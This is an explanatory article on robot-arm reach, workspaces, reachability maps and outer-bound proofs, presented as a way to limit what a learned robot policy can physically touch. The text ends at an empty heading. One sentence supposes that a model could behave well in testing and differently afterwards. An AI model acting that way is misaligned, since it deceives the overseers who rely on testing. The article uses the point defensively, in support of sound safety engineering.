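# Using a robot's reach and workspace to bound what an embodied AI can physically affect

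## What does it mean for a robot to reach a place, and why bound it?

A robot arm is a chain of rigid pieces connected by powered joints, with one end on a fixed base and a gripper or tool at the other. Because the pieces are rigid and most joints have a limited range of motion, the arm can touch only a definite region of space, called its workspace. Engineers compute the workspace when choosing a robot for a job and deciding where to mount it.

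The same calculation is useful in AI safety. Learned policies control a growing number of robots. A learned policy is a trained model that turns camera images and other observations into robot actions. Nobody can list in advance every action such a model will output, but the arm's geometry stays the same regardless. So before switching the model on, anyone who knows the arm's dimensions can calculate a limit on what the arm could touch.

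### Links, joints and workspaces

Engineers call the rigid pieces of a robot arm links. A revolute joint lets one link turn against the next like a hinge, and a prismatic joint lets it slide. Most joints have mechanical stops. The University of Illinois' *Chapter 5. Robot Kinematics* treats these as a range of permitted values that stays the same whatever the rest of the arm is doing. A few joints, such as the one that spins a drill bit, have no stops.

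A robot's configuration is the full list of its joint values at one moment. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the final draft of the international standard for robot terms, defines it as the set of values that "completely determines the shape of the robot". The configuration space is the set of all configurations. For an ordinary arm on a fixed base, this space is a box with one side per joint, each as long as that joint's range. The free part of the box contains the configurations in which the arm hits nothing.

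Forward kinematics computes the pose of the end-effector, meaning the position and orientation of the gripper or tool, from the joint values. There is always exactly one answer, and software finds it in microseconds. Inverse kinematics (IK) looks for joint values that produce a wanted pose, and there may be no solution, one or several. The University of Illinois' *Chapter 6. Inverse Kinematics* gives a rule of thumb that holds for almost every target: an arm with fewer joints than the task has requirements has no solution, an arm with the same number has finitely many, and an arm with more has either none or a continuous family of them. A full pose in three dimensions takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm needs at least six joints to reach arbitrary poses. Engineers call an arm with more joints than it needs redundant, and the extra joints let it reach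 around obstacles.

The two standard ways of solving IK differ considerably in how well they show whether an arm can reach a target. An analytic solution, where one exists, gives every configuration that reaches the target or shows that there are none. A numerical solver starts from a guess and improves it step by step. It works for any arm, but it finds at most one solution from each guess, and when it fails, the target may still be reachable because another guess might succeed.

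The textbook *Robot Modeling and Control* defines an arm's reachable workspace as all the points it can reach, and its dexterous workspace as the subset it can reach with the end-effector in every orientation. *Sim4RAD* (2026), a toolkit for designing robot arms, computes the two differently. It finds what is reachable at all by sampling tens of millions of joint values and marking where the arm's end lands. It finds what is reachable in a useful posture by trying many approach directions at each position and reporting the fraction that have a collision-free solution. The two results can differ substantially for a redundant arm. A designer needs both, but a safety limit has to start from the reachable workspace, because an arm can knock over a glass whatever the orientation of its end-effector.

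Neither workspace accounts for the robot's surroundings. The Illinois text defines reachability "in the absence of obstacles" and leaves open whether to count configurations in which the robot hits itself. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) follows the usual practice in mapping the reach of a humanoid robot with extra limbs. It draws 5 million random configurations per arm, discards those with detected self-collisions, and leaves out the surroundings.

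### A two-link arm

The smallest useful example is an arm that moves in a flat plane, like a desk lamp laid on its side. Let the link from shoulder to elbow measure 0.5 m and the link from elbow to tip 0.4 m. The shoulder angle $q_1$ can go 170° either way from straight ahead. The elbow angle $q_2$ is zero when the arm is straight and can go 150° either way. The configuration space is then a rectangle, 340° by 300°, and forward kinematics puts the tip at

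$$x = 0.5\cos q_1 + 0.4\cos(q_1+q_2), \qquad y = 0.5\sin q_1 + 0.4\sin(q_1+q_2).$$

How far is the tip from the base? Shoulder, elbow and tip form a triangle with two sides of known length, and the angle inside it at the elbow is $180° - q_2$. The law of cosines gives the third side, $r$:

$$r^2 = 0.5^2 + 0.4^2 - 2(0.5)(0.4)\cos(180°-q_2) = 0.41 + 0.40\cos q_2.$$

The shoulder angle has dropped out. Turning the shoulder swings the tip around the base without bringing it nearer or taking it farther away.

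With the arm straight, $\cos q_2 = 1$ and $r = \sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$ m, the sum of the two links. If the elbow could fold completely, $\cos q_2$ would be −1 and $r$ would be 0.1 m, the difference between them. Northwestern University's *Inverse Kinematics of Open Chains* gives the same result for two-link arms in general, which can reach a ring between circles of radius $L_1 - L_2$ and $L_1 + L_2$. But this elbow stops at 150°, where the cosine is about −0.866, so the tip can come no closer than $\sqrt{0.41 - 0.346}$, or about 0.25 m. The stop removes roughly 0.17 m² of the ring's 2.5 m².

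The shoulder limit keeps a straight arm out of a 20° wedge of the ring behind the base, but with the elbow bent, the tip can reach nearly all of that wedge. Only a sliver at the rim, about 31 cm wide and less than 2 cm deep, stays out of reach. The tip can reach a point 0.85 m directly behind the base, but not one at 0.89 m.

Solving the distance formula for the elbow gives the IK test, $\cos q_2 = (r^2 - 0.41)/0.40$. A target at 1.0 m would need a cosine of 1.475, so no configuration reaches it. A target at 0.64 m needs a cosine of zero, so the elbow can reach it by bending 90° to either side. At 0.2 m the formula gives two solutions of about ±158°, both past the elbow's stops. In practice, many IK solutions break a joint limit or put the arm through something solid, and someone has to check for that separately.

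This arm has no dexterous workspace. It needs both joints to place the tip, so the last link can reach a given point from at most two directions. If we add a 0.1 m hand on a freely turning wrist and ignore the shoulder limit, the end of the hand can reach from about 0.15 m to 1.0 m, but it can take every orientation only between about 0.35 m and 0.8 m. A longer hand would widen the first range and narrow the second.

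The arm's tip cannot reach the hole in the middle of the ring, but the upper link constantly passes over it, so a finger placed 0.2 m from the shoulder is not safe. The outer circle, by contrast, limits the whole arm. No part of the arm can extend past 0.9 m, apart from the thickness of the links.

### Reachable ever, and reachable soon

Under these definitions, a point belongs to the workspace if some configuration puts the tip there, regardless of how long the arm would take to arrive or how much the motors can lift.

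Control engineers mean something else by a "reachable set". They start from the state of a system, which for an arm means its joint velocities as well as its joint values (four numbers for the two-link arm). Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, define it as

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, \xi(t;\, x(0), u(\cdot)) \;:\; x(0) \in \mathcal{X}^0,\; u(\theta) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } \theta \in [0,t] \,\}.$$

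Here $\xi$ is the state at time $t$ of a system that started in state $x(0)$ and received the inputs $u$. The set contains every state the system can be in at time $t$, given the permitted starting states $\mathcal{X}^0$ and the permitted inputs $\mathcal{U}$. It depends on where the robot is now, how fast it is moving, how strong its motors are and how much time has passed.

Suppose that neither joint of the two-link arm can turn faster than one radian per second. The tip then moves at no more than 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 m/s, so in the next tenth of a second it stays within 13 cm of its current position. This 13 cm disc is a rough outer bound on the tip's time-bounded reachable set, and it is far smaller than the ring.

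As long as the joint stops hold, every tip position in a reachable set also lies in the kinematic workspace. The workspace can also include positions outside the reachable set, since an arm with a weak motor and a heavy load may never lift its tip to some places its geometry allows. The workspace is the right guide for deciding where to put a cabinet, while the time-bounded reachable set matters when a person leans in and a controller has to decide whether to brake.

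### Outer and inner bounds

For most real systems, nobody can compute either set exactly. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) describes the exact reachable set as intractable in general, and Wetzlinger and colleagues write that it can be obtained only in rare special cases. Engineers compute approximations instead. An outer bound contains every reachable place and perhaps others, so it can prove that a system is safe. An inner bound, which contains only reachable places but may miss some, can prove that a system is unsafe.

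Take the 0.9 m disc around the shoulder as an outer bound for the two-link arm, and place three objects in the plane:

- A shelf 1.0 m away lies outside the disc, so the arm cannot touch it.
- A cup stands 0.64 m straight ahead. One configuration that reaches it settles the matter.
- A switch sits 0.89 m directly behind the base. It is inside the disc, so the disc offers no assurance about it, and yet the arm cannot touch it, because it lies in the sliver that the shoulder limit removes.

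The switch is a false alarm, which wastes some floor space or requires extra work on a tighter bound but hurts nobody. Treating a reachable object as out of reach is worse, because someone could get hurt. A thousand sampled configurations, or a thousand recorded runs of a policy, give only an inner bound, so an object that none of them touched may still be within reach.

Computation can sometimes close the gap between the two kinds of bound. Wetzlinger and colleagues built an algorithm that keeps its outer bound within a chosen distance of the exact set, shrinks that bound to get an inner one, and refines both until it proves or disproves the safety requirement. The algorithm works for linear systems, but a jointed arm's equations of motion are nonlinear, so for arms some gap usually remains.

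An outer bound must also allow for differences between the robot as designed and the robot as built. *Robot Modeling and Control* lists machining errors, gear backlash and links that bend under load, and notes that most robots measure their joint positions and only infer where the end-effector is. If each link in the example could be 1 mm longer than specified, the outer radius is 0.902 m. The bound must also include the gripper, which is easier to forget. ISO's definition of a "manipulator" excludes the end-effector, so a bound for the manipulator alone stops at the mounting plate.

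### Why the bound does not depend on the model

The 0.9 m limit follows from the lengths of the arm's two links. It holds for every pair of joint angles, and joint angles are all that a controller of this arm can set. The limit is therefore the same whether a hand-written program, a learned policy or an intruder who has taken over the network connection controls the arm. Training can make a policy better at reaching places inside the 0.9 m circle, but it can't enlarge the circle, so the limit also applies to future models.

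Watching a policy run for a month shows only what that version did, with those instructions, in those rooms. A new instruction or retraining can change the behaviour, and a model could conceivably behave well during testing and differently afterwards. The geometric argument from the robot's reach doesn't assume good behaviour, so none of this weakens it.

The bound relies on facts about the hardware. The outer radius depends only on the link lengths and a fixed base. The inner radius of 0.25 m also depends on the elbow stop. If that stop is only a setting that the controlling software can rewrite, the inner radius drops to 0.1 m and the outer radius stays the same. Both radii are for an empty-handed arm, and a robot that uses a tool, throws an object or moves on wheels can affect things farther away.

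The drawback of this independence is that the bound covers only where the robot can act, not whether the act does harm. The same tip position, 0.64 m from the shoulder, can be used to stir a pot or to tip it over somebody, and the bound is identical in both cases. The protection comes from laying out the space so that whatever the robot must never touch is outside the circle, and a person who walks into the circle is no longer protected.

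Bounding a robot's reach shortens the list of hazards to consider, but it can't eliminate them all, because a useful robot has to reach things it could damage. A kitchen arm has to reach the knives to cook, for example, so other safeguards are still needed within its reach. But if the gas valve is on the far wall, 2 m from the shoulder and out of reach, nobody needs to check whether the policy can handle gas valves safely, at least while the arm is empty-handed and the base stays bolted down.

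### From what a policy does to what geometry allows

People use "the robot can reach it" for several different claims, most of them weaker than the one a safety limit needs. In a fixed scene where the arm may not touch or push anything on its way, the places the robot "can reach" form a series of sets, listed here from smallest to largest. A position belongs to a set if at least one orientation there qualifies. A planner is a program that searches for a collision-free path from one configuration to another.

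| Set | What can enlarge it with the robot's hardware unchanged |
|---|---|
| Places a learned policy gets to | Retraining, a new instruction, another attempt |
| Places a planner finds a path to | More computing time, a better algorithm |
| Places to which a collision-free path exists | A different starting configuration, a moved obstacle |
| Poses with a collision-free IK solution | A moved obstacle |
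| The kinematic workspace | Nothing |
| The outer bound | Nothing (a sharper calculation can only shrink it) |

The first two rows are in the order one would normally expect, but that order isn't guaranteed, because a policy may happen to find a route that the planner missed. Any route that either one finds shows that a path exists, so both sets lie within the third. From the third row on, each set contains the one before it.

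A single obstacle can make the set of points with a collision-free IK solution smaller than the kinematic workspace. For example, a thin post could stand in the two-link arm's plane, 0.3 m from the shoulder and directly to the left, at 90°. The arm can reach the point 0.9 m out in the same direction only when fully straight, and the straight arm would run through the post. That point is therefore in the kinematic workspace but has no collision-free IK solution.

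A point 0.8 m out at 150° is behind the post and to the left. The arm can rest there without touching anything, with the shoulder at about 126° and the elbow at 55°. The mirror-image posture would need the shoulder at 174°, past its stop. If the arm starts out pointing straight ahead, the upper link has to sweep through 90° to get to 126°, and at 90° it hits the post whatever the elbow does. The arm can't go round the other way because the shoulder stops at −170°. So the point has a collision-free solution, but no collision-free path leads to it from that start. The switch behind the base, at 0.89 m, shows the difference between the last two rows because it is inside the disc but outside the workspace.

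The sets in all but the last two rows of the table can grow without anyone altering the robot. For example, the post keeps the arm from the point at 150° only while it stands there, and once contact is possible, the robot may knock it down. The kinematic workspace doesn't grow this way, but people are unlikely to know it exactly for an arm with six or seven joints, and an estimate that falls short of it is an inner bound. A limit that people mean to rely on therefore has to be based on the outermost set. The two-link arm cannot touch a valve that is more than 0.9 m from its shoulder, plus a margin for tolerances and the thickness of the links. A planner's failure to find a path after an hour of searching doesn't establish that the valve is out of reach, and neither does the fact that a policy has never tried to reach it.

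## How is a map of a robot's reach built, and how wrong can it be?

The law of cosines gave the exact reach of the two-link arm. An arm with six or seven joints, moving in three dimensions, rarely has a formula that simple, so engineers usually estimate its workspace by computing millions of poses and recording them in a grid. The resulting reachability map shows, for each small cube of space, whether the end-effector can get there and from which directions.

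### Filling the grid with random configurations

Monte Carlo estimation, a common way to fill such a grid, starts with every cell unmarked and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random value for each joint, within that joint's limits.
2. Discard the configuration if the robot would hit itself.
3. Apply forward kinematics to get the end-effector's pose.
4. Mark the cell that contains this pose.

Trying every configuration of a robot arm is impractical. Porges (2014), in *Analysis and applications of reachability and capability maps for robotic manipulators*, a master's thesis from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), considers an arm with seven joints that each turn through 300°. In steps of one degree, the arm has 2.2 × 10¹⁷ configurations. Computing them all would take almost 14,000 years at 500 poses per millisecond, the speed he assumes.

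So somebody has to decide when to stop sampling. Porges stops once fewer than 1% of the last million samples mark anything new, or 0.1% for a more thorough map. It is easy to read too much into this rule. It means that the next sample has about a 1% chance of landing somewhere reachable but still unmarked. That limits how much of the configuration space leads to the missing cells, but not how many cells are missing, because a great many rarely visited cells can share the 1%. If a fraction $p$ of configurations leads to a given cell, then $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability

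$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If only one configuration in ten million reaches a cell, that cell still has a 37% chance of being unmarked after ten million random samples. A random-number generator with a period of 2³² starts repeating after about 537 million configurations of an eight-joint arm, and more sampling then finds nothing new.

### Where the samples are scarce

Drawing the joint values uniformly doesn't spread the end-effector uniformly through space. Porges plotted a billion samples and found that they pile up near singular configurations, in which the joints can turn a good deal while the hand barely moves. The two-link arm shows why. Small changes in its two joint angles sweep the tip over an area of

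$$dA = 0.5 \times 0.4 \times |\sin q_2| \, dq_1 \, dq_2.$$

When the elbow is nearly straight, many configurations cover very little area because $\sin q_2$ is close to zero, so the outermost centimetre of the workspace gets 11.5% of the samples but makes up only 2.4% of the area. Samples are sparsest about 0.64 m from the shoulder, where the elbow is bent 90° and the same number of configurations covers the most area.

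That helps in finding the outer edge, but it depends on the arm having only one elbow. Suppose we divide the same 0.9 m into three equal links, with two elbows that each bend 150° either way. The tip now reaches the last centimetre only when both elbows are nearly straight, which happens in about 1.3% of samples. With four links and three elbows, the figure is about 0.15%. Ten thousand samples would then put around 15 points in the outermost centimetre, to cover a rim more than 5 m long. Extra joints therefore leave fewer samples at the edge, where someone would want to paint a safety line on the floor.

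### Asking a solver about each pose

The alternative is to start from places instead of joint values. Zacharias, Borst and Hirzinger introduced maps of this kind at DLR in *Capturing robot workspace structure* (2007). Their method puts a sphere inside each cell and spreads points evenly over its surface. The line from each point to the centre is a direction from which the hand could approach. The hand can also roll about that line, so the method tries several roll angles for each direction. Every combination of cell, direction and roll is one target pose, and an IK solver checks whether any configuration reaches it.

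The number of poses to check grows quickly. Rudorfer (2024), in *RM4D*, rebuilt this kind of map for the Franka Panda, a seven-joint research arm, with 5 cm cells, 200 approach directions and 12 roll angles. That makes 2,400 poses per cell and 114 million in total. Porges found that his solver could check about 10 poses per millisecond, a fiftieth of the speed of forward kinematics.

In exchange, the solver tests every pose on the list, whereas random sampling may miss some. Porges describes this as a guarantee that the method explores the whole workspace, but the solver checks only the pose at the centre of each bin (a small range of positions and orientations) and applies the result to the rest of the bin. A numerical solver can also fail on a pose that the arm can reach.

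Porges combined the two methods by starting with random sampling, which marks the easy bins quickly, and switching to the solver when new markings become rare. The solver then checks only the bins that are still unmarked.

### Scoring a cell

A six-dimensional grid is hard to look at, so Zacharias and her colleagues gave each cell a score, the reachability index:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{reachable poses tested in the cell}}{\text{all poses tested in the cell}}.$$

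A cell that scores 100 belongs to the dexterous workspace, at least at the grid's resolution, while one that scores 3 belongs to the reachable workspace but the hand can get there in only a few orientations. Researchers at DLR call a map of these scores a capability map. The score doesn't show which directions work, so *The Capability Map*, by Zacharias, Borst and Hirzinger, also fits simple shapes to the reachable directions. Near the outer border these are mostly cones, because the hand can approach from only one side. In the middle they are mostly cylinders, and the robot can grasp a bottle standing there in many more ways.

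An arm that can reach a pose may not be able to move freely from it. The two-link arm can touch a point on its rim, for example, but can't push any farther outward. Vahrenkamp and Asfour, in *Representing the Robot's Workspace through Constrained Manipulability Analysis*, score cells by how freely the hand can move. They start from the Jacobian, the matrix that converts small joint movements into small hand movements, and compare how easily the hand moves in its easiest and hardest directions. Then they reduce the matrix entries when a joint is close to its limit or the arm is close to the robot's body. A joint near its upper limit can still move down freely, so they calculate the penalties separately for each of the 64 combinations of positive and negative movement along six axes.

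Many configurations can lead to the same cell, and the map records the best score of any sample in each cell. Vahrenkamp and Asfour call this an "optimistic view" of the robot's abilities. Building the map took six hours for a ten-joint chain of torso and arm on the humanoid robot ARMAR-III.

Memory limits how fine any of these maps can be. A cube 3 m on a side, cut into 5 cm cells and 20° steps of orientation, has about 1.3 billion bins, which take up more than a gigabyte at one byte each. A map of every combination of poses for two hands would need 1,600 petabytes, so Vahrenkamp and Asfour store only the midpoint between the hands and their relative position, without orientations.

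### A map with four dimensions

Rudorfer shrank the single-arm map by using two features that most arms have or nearly have. If the last wrist joint can turn all the way round and its axis lines up with the approach direction, the roll angle never affects whether the arm can reach a pose. If the base joint can also turn all the way round, swinging the whole arm about the vertical axis doesn't affect this either. The map then needs only four numbers: the height of the hand, the angle between its approach direction and the vertical, and two coordinates for where the base stands relative to the hand. For the Panda, this cuts the map from 114 million bins to 1.7 million.

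A smaller grid also takes fewer samples to fill. RM4D passed 95% accuracy after 3 or 4 million samples, depending on the arm, while a Zacharias-style grid without roll angles needed 15 to 25 million. scikit-robot's *Reachability Map*, the manual page of an open-source toolkit, lists a default of 2 million samples for 5 cm cells with 50 orientation bins. That is enough for a picture of the workspace, but it may not find the edges.

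After 100 million samples, the RM4D map correctly marked about 99% of the reachable test poses as reachable. Roughly a third of the million test poses were reachable, so the remaining 1% is more than 3,000 poses that the arm could reach but the map marked as unreachable.

The Panda breaks both assumptions, since its base and wrist turn only 166° either way. Rudorfer varied these limits in a simulated copy of the arm. Narrowing them from 180° to 160° barely changed the map's accuracy, and narrowing them to 150° lowered it by only 0.2%. The share of reachable poses that the map recognised stayed the same throughout, because treating a joint as freer than it is can add poses to the map but can't remove any. For a safety limit, it is better to overestimate the arm's reach in this way than to underestimate it.

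### Errors in both directions

A marked bin may contain poses that the arm can't take, because one sample anywhere in the bin marks all of it. Roboticists call this a false positive. The map can also have false negatives, which are bins the arm can reach but that were left unmarked because no sample landed there or the solver failed. False positives are the bigger nuisance when a robot is choosing a grasp, since it wastes time on grasps that won't work. For a safety limit, false negatives are the dangerous error, because the arm can reach places that the map shows as out of reach.

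Porges measured both on the KUKA Lightweight Robot, a seven-joint arm. He drew 300,000 random poses from the box around the robot's workspace and checked each map against an IK solver at those poses. The maps below all use 100 approach directions and 20 roll angles, and the error rates are shares of all the poses tested.

| How the map was built | Cell size | Marked but unreachable | Reachable but unmarked | Build time |
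|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, stop at 1% new | 5 cm | 6.0% | 1.5% | 10 minutes |
| Random sampling, stop at 0.1% new | 5 cm | 7.8% | 0.2% | 36 minutes |
| IK solver | 5 cm | 1.8% | 1.8% | 42 minutes |
| Hybrid, switch at 10% new | 5 cm | 4.4% | 0.8% | 21 minutes |
| Random sampling, stop at 1% new | 1 cm | 3.8% | 1.8% | 18 hours |
| Random sampling, stop at 0.1% new | 1 cm | 5.0% | 0.4% | 58 hours |
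| IK solver | 1 cm | 1.3% | 1.3% | 86 hours |
| Hybrid, switch at 10% new | 1 cm | 2.8% | 2.6% | 12 hours |

The 5 cm maps take up 9.7 MB and the 1 cm maps 1.1 GB.

Sampling for longer made the 5 cm map slightly less accurate overall, because the extra samples marked more mostly unreachable bins as reachable. But it also cut the dangerous error, missing poses the robot can reach, to less than a sixth of its earlier level. Although the solver's map has the best overall accuracy at that size, it missed about eight times as many reachable poses as the long sampling run, despite the solver's guarantee of complete exploration. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong basis for choosing between these maps for safety.

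Smaller cells don't solve this. *RichMap* (Lu, Ma and Pan, 2026) mapped four common arms with 5 cm and 2 cm cells, building each map within a day on a consumer graphics card. It reports false positives as a share of unreachable poses only, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Porges's. With the smaller cells, false positives fell from 3.6–6.3% to 1.5–2.8%, but the share of reachable poses that the maps missed rose slightly for all four arms, from 0.8–1.8% to 1.1–1.9%. The number of stored poses grew from 10–18 million to 141–260 million. A smaller cell covers less of the unsampled space around each sample, so the map marks fewer unsampled reachable poses as reachable.

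Lu and colleagues also tested the older designs at 5 cm. RM4D marked 3.5% to 5.8% of the unreachable poses as reachable, depending on the arm, and a capability map in the style of Zacharias marked 5.2% to 8.2%. These error rates are somewhat lower than they would be for poses within the arm's radius alone, because the test included poses beyond it, which almost any map gets right.

Lu and colleagues attribute false positives to cells that straddle the boundary of what is reachable. Porges plotted his errors by position and found few near the inner and outer edges of the workspace and many in regions of medium dexterity. The two findings are consistent if the boundary is between reachable and unreachable poses, not positions. That boundary cuts through many bins in a cell where the hand can take half of all orientations, but through few at the rim, where the hand fits in only a few orientations.

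A safety limit only has to cover the reachable workspace, and one marked bin is enough to show that a cell is reachable. A cell in the middle of the workspace with 900 of its 2,000 bins marked is therefore counted as reachable, no matter how many other bins the map has missed. A cell at the rim may have only a handful of reachable bins, and sampling can miss all of them and so miss the cell. The published error rates are averages over poses throughout the workspace, so they are of very little use for estimating how often this happens.

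The evaluations may also undercount false negatives, because all three treat a pose as unreachable if an IK solver can't find a solution. Rudorfer gives the solver up to 100 attempts, and counts a configuration as a success even if the hand ends up as much as 25 mm from the target. If the solver and the map both miss a reachable pose, the test still counts the map as correct. One can avoid the solver by drawing new random configurations and checking whether the map contains the poses they lead to, since those poses are certainly reachable. But new samples are scarce in the same regions as the samples used to build the map, so this test rarely checks the regions where the map is most likely to be wrong.

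### Checking a published figure

Workspace figures also go wrong for simpler reasons. Sulaiman, Amarnath and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Control of Manipulators*, analysed a KUKA LBR iiwa 14 arm with a gripper for use in automated laboratories. They report a maximum reach of 0.78 m and a "dexterous workspace volume" of 1.93 m³. A full sphere with a radius of 0.78 m holds

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\pi (0.78)^3 \approx 1.99 \text{ m}^3,$$

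so the hand would have to be able to take every orientation in 97% of the sphere.

The published figure is too large for a dexterous workspace. The hand can point in every direction at a given spot only if the wrist can reach every side of that spot. The paper's list of link lengths puts the wrist 0.126 m from the end of the arm. If the end reaches 0.78 m, the wrist reaches 0.654 m, and the dexterous workspace can extend to at most 0.654 − 0.126 = 0.528 m from the shoulder. A sphere of that radius has a volume of 0.62 m³, less than a third of the published figure, and the gripper would make it smaller still. Sulaiman and colleagues computed "all feasible positions" by forward kinematics within the joint limits, which yields the reachable workspace, so that is probably what the published figure measures.

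The 0.78 m is doubtful too. The same list gives 0.34 m from the base to the next joint, then 0.74 m, 0.40 m and 0.126 m. On the most cautious reading, the 0.74 m is the elbow's height above the base, which leaves 0.40 m between shoulder and elbow. Even then, the straight arm reaches 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.126 = 0.926 m from the shoulder without a gripper, so a safety line at 0.78 m would be almost 15 cm too close. Adding up the link lengths takes a minute and is worth doing before trusting any sampled maximum.

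### What the maps are good for

These errors matter little for the jobs that roboticists built the maps to do. Vahrenkamp and Asfour gave ARMAR-III a water bottle with 1,000 stored grasps. Picking the best one took 9.97 seconds when the robot had to solve IK for every grasp, 2.24 seconds when a plain reachability map first removed the grasps it marked as unreachable, and 0.01 seconds when the map also held the grasps' scores. The robot still solves IK for the grasp it picks, so it loses only a few milliseconds if the map wrongly marks a bin as reachable. If the map misses a reachable bin, the robot loses a grasp it could probably do without.

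Choosing where to put the base is similar. Porges compared two mounting points for an arm on a satellite meant to catch another satellite in front of it. On the top face, the arm could take more than three quarters of all orientations in 30.7 m³ of space, but only 5.1 m³ of that was in front. Mounting it on the front face reduced the total to 23.5 m³ but increased the part in front to 10.5 m³. For a robot on wheels, software can use the map in reverse to look up the base positions that would put an object within reach. *Reuleaux* (2017) is an open-source library for this, and Rudorfer's method took about 2.5 seconds to find a position from which a robot could grasp any of four objects, given 800 possible grasps.

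Maps can help learned policies too. Lu and colleagues took a policy trained to push blocks with one arm and ran it on a smaller arm, the UR3, where it succeeded 65% of the time. When they compared the two arms' maps and steered the policy away from regions where the arms' reach differs, success rose to 91%. The steering makes some movements less likely but doesn't prevent any of them.

The maps have other problems as safety limits besides missed cells. They follow a single point on the end-effector and ignore the rest of the arm. They also leave out configurations in which the robot appears to collide with itself or its surroundings. *Reachability and Dexterity*, by Porges, Lampariello and colleagues, models the robot as spheres and cylinders, which users can enlarge for more cautious collision avoidance. Enlarging them is sensible for motion planning, but it makes the mapped workspace too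 small for a safety limit, because it rules out configurations that the real arm can take. The mapped workspace is also too small if the map includes a table that somebody later moves.

One remedy is to add a margin around the marked cells, but choosing a wide enough margin requires calculating how far the hand can get between one sampled configuration and the next. Taking more samples is not a substitute for that calculation. Without it, the sampled configurations give only an inner bound on the robot's reach, so we can use them to show that a proposed safety line is too close, but not that it is far enough away.

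## Can a place be proved out of reach?

To prove that a place is out of reach, we have to rule out every configuration of the robot, including the infinitely many between any two samples of a map. Several methods can do this. The quickest takes a minute with a pencil, and the most thorough can take hours on a group of servers.

### A sphere around the shoulder

A straight line is the shortest path between two points, so the tip of an arm can never be farther from the shoulder than the combined length of the links. This limit gives the 0.9 m disc for the two-link arm and a sphere in three dimensions. The links of real arms are often bent, so the length to add is the straight-line distance from each joint to the next. The total also includes the gripper and any sliding joints at full extension.

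The sphere can be smaller if it is centred on the shoulder instead of the base, provided no joint moves the shoulder. This is true of many arms, because the first joint turns everything about a vertical axis that passes through the shoulder. The KUKA arm from the previous section has a 0.34 m column, followed on the cautious reading by lengths of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.126 m. A sphere centred on the foot of the column needs a radius of 1.266 m, while one centred on the shoulder needs only 0.926 m and has 39% of the volume.

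The sphere doesn't account for joint limits, so it can't be used to prove that the switch 0.89 m behind the two-link arm is out of reach. That proof has to use the shoulder joint's stop.

### Turning a grid into an outer bound

A grid of configurations gives an outer bound once we know how far the tip can move between grid points. Let $R_i$ be the greatest possible distance from the tip to the axis of joint $i$. If only that joint turns, the tip follows an arc of radius at most $R_i$, so it moves by at most $R_i$ times the angle in radians.

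Now divide the range of each joint into steps of size $\Delta_i$, and compute the tip's position at the centre of every cell in the resulting grid. Any configuration lies in some cell, so each of its joint values is within half a step of the value at the centre. If we turn the joints one at a time from the centre's values to the actual ones, the tip moves by at most

$$\rho = \sum_i R_i \, \frac{\Delta_i}{2}.$$

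Balls of radius $\rho$ around the computed positions therefore cover everything the tip can reach. For a sliding joint, $R_i$ is 1 and the step is a length.

For the two-link arm, $R_1$ is 0.9 m and $R_2$ is 0.4 m. Half of a 2° step is 0.01745 radians, so the balls need a radius of 1.3 × 0.01745, or about 23 mm. The grid has 170 × 150 = 25,500 cells. The balls leave a hole with a radius of 0.236 m around the shoulder, slightly smaller than the true 0.252 m. At the outer edge they extend to 0.923 m, which is a looser bound than the plain sphere gives. But the tip has to lie within both bounds, so we can keep only their overlap.

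The arm's tip can get within 7 mm of the switch, so balls with a 23 mm radius still cover it. With half-degree steps, the radius falls to 5.7 mm and no ball touches the switch, which proves that the tip can't reach it. This requires checking 408,000 configurations, which takes less than a second at the 500 poses per millisecond that Porges assumes.

The proof fails if the grid leaves out configurations in which the arm hits itself, because another configuration in the same cell may be free of collisions. The balls cover only the tip of the arm. Bounding the rest of the arm requires repeating the calculation for other points on it, using the distances from the joint axes to those points.

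More joints make the grid take much longer to compute. On a seven-joint arm with the KUKA's lengths, the values of $R_i$ are 0.926, 0.926, 0.526, 0.526, 0.126, 0.126 and 0 m. The last is zero because that joint spins the tip without moving it. The values add up to 3.156 m, so 2° steps need a margin of 55 mm. If each of the other six joints turns through 300°, the grid has 1.1 × 10¹³ configurations, which would take almost nine months to compute. Steps of 10° cut this to 24 minutes but widen the margin to 280 mm.

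The steps don't have to be equally fine everywhere. To protect a single valve, a program can start with a few large cells, discard every cell whose ball misses the valve, and divide only the others. This eliminates most of the joint space early.

### Where the edges are

Another approach is to compute the border of the workspace and leave the interior alone. It relies on the Jacobian matrix, each column of which holds the tip's velocity when one joint turns at one radian per second. For the two-link arm,

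$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5\sin q_1 - 0.4\sin(q_1+q_2) & -0.4\sin(q_1+q_2) \\ 0.5\cos q_1 + 0.4\cos(q_1+q_2) & 0.4\cos(q_1+q_2)\end{pmatrix}, \quad \det J = 0.2\sin q_2.$$

The rank of the Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which the joints can move the tip. If the Jacobian has full rank and no joint is at its limit, small joint movements can move the tip in any direction. The tip is then surrounded by reachable points, so it can't be on the edge of the workspace. Every point on the edge must therefore come from a configuration where the Jacobian loses rank or a joint is at its limit.

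The determinant is zero when the elbow is straight, which gives the 0.9 m circle. It is also zero at 180°, but the elbow's stop prevents it from bending that far. The elbow's stops give the inner circle, and each of the shoulder's stops gives an arc that the tip draws as the elbow bends. These curves contain the whole edge of the workspace, but much of their length lies inside the workspace. With the shoulder at 170°, for example, the elbow can swing through 300°, but only about 22.5° of the resulting arc borders the unreachable sliver behind the base. The arm can also reach the rest of the arc with its elbow bent the other way, and the tip can then move across it.

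For an arm with many joints, or a machine whose links form closed loops, listing these curves by hand is hopeless. Bohigas, Manubens and Ros, in *A Complete Method for Workspace Boundary Determination on General Structure Manipulators*, let a computer find all of them. They first turn joint limits into equations. If a joint angle $q$ has to stay between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, they introduce an extra variable $t$ and require

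$$\cos q = t^2 + \cos\alpha.$$

Since $t^2$ can't be negative, the equation has a solution only when the joint is within its limits. At a stop, $t$ is zero, and a small change in $t$ has almost no effect on $t^2$. A single rank condition on the whole system therefore finds the edges caused by joint stops as well as those caused by straight arms.

### Shrinking and splitting boxes

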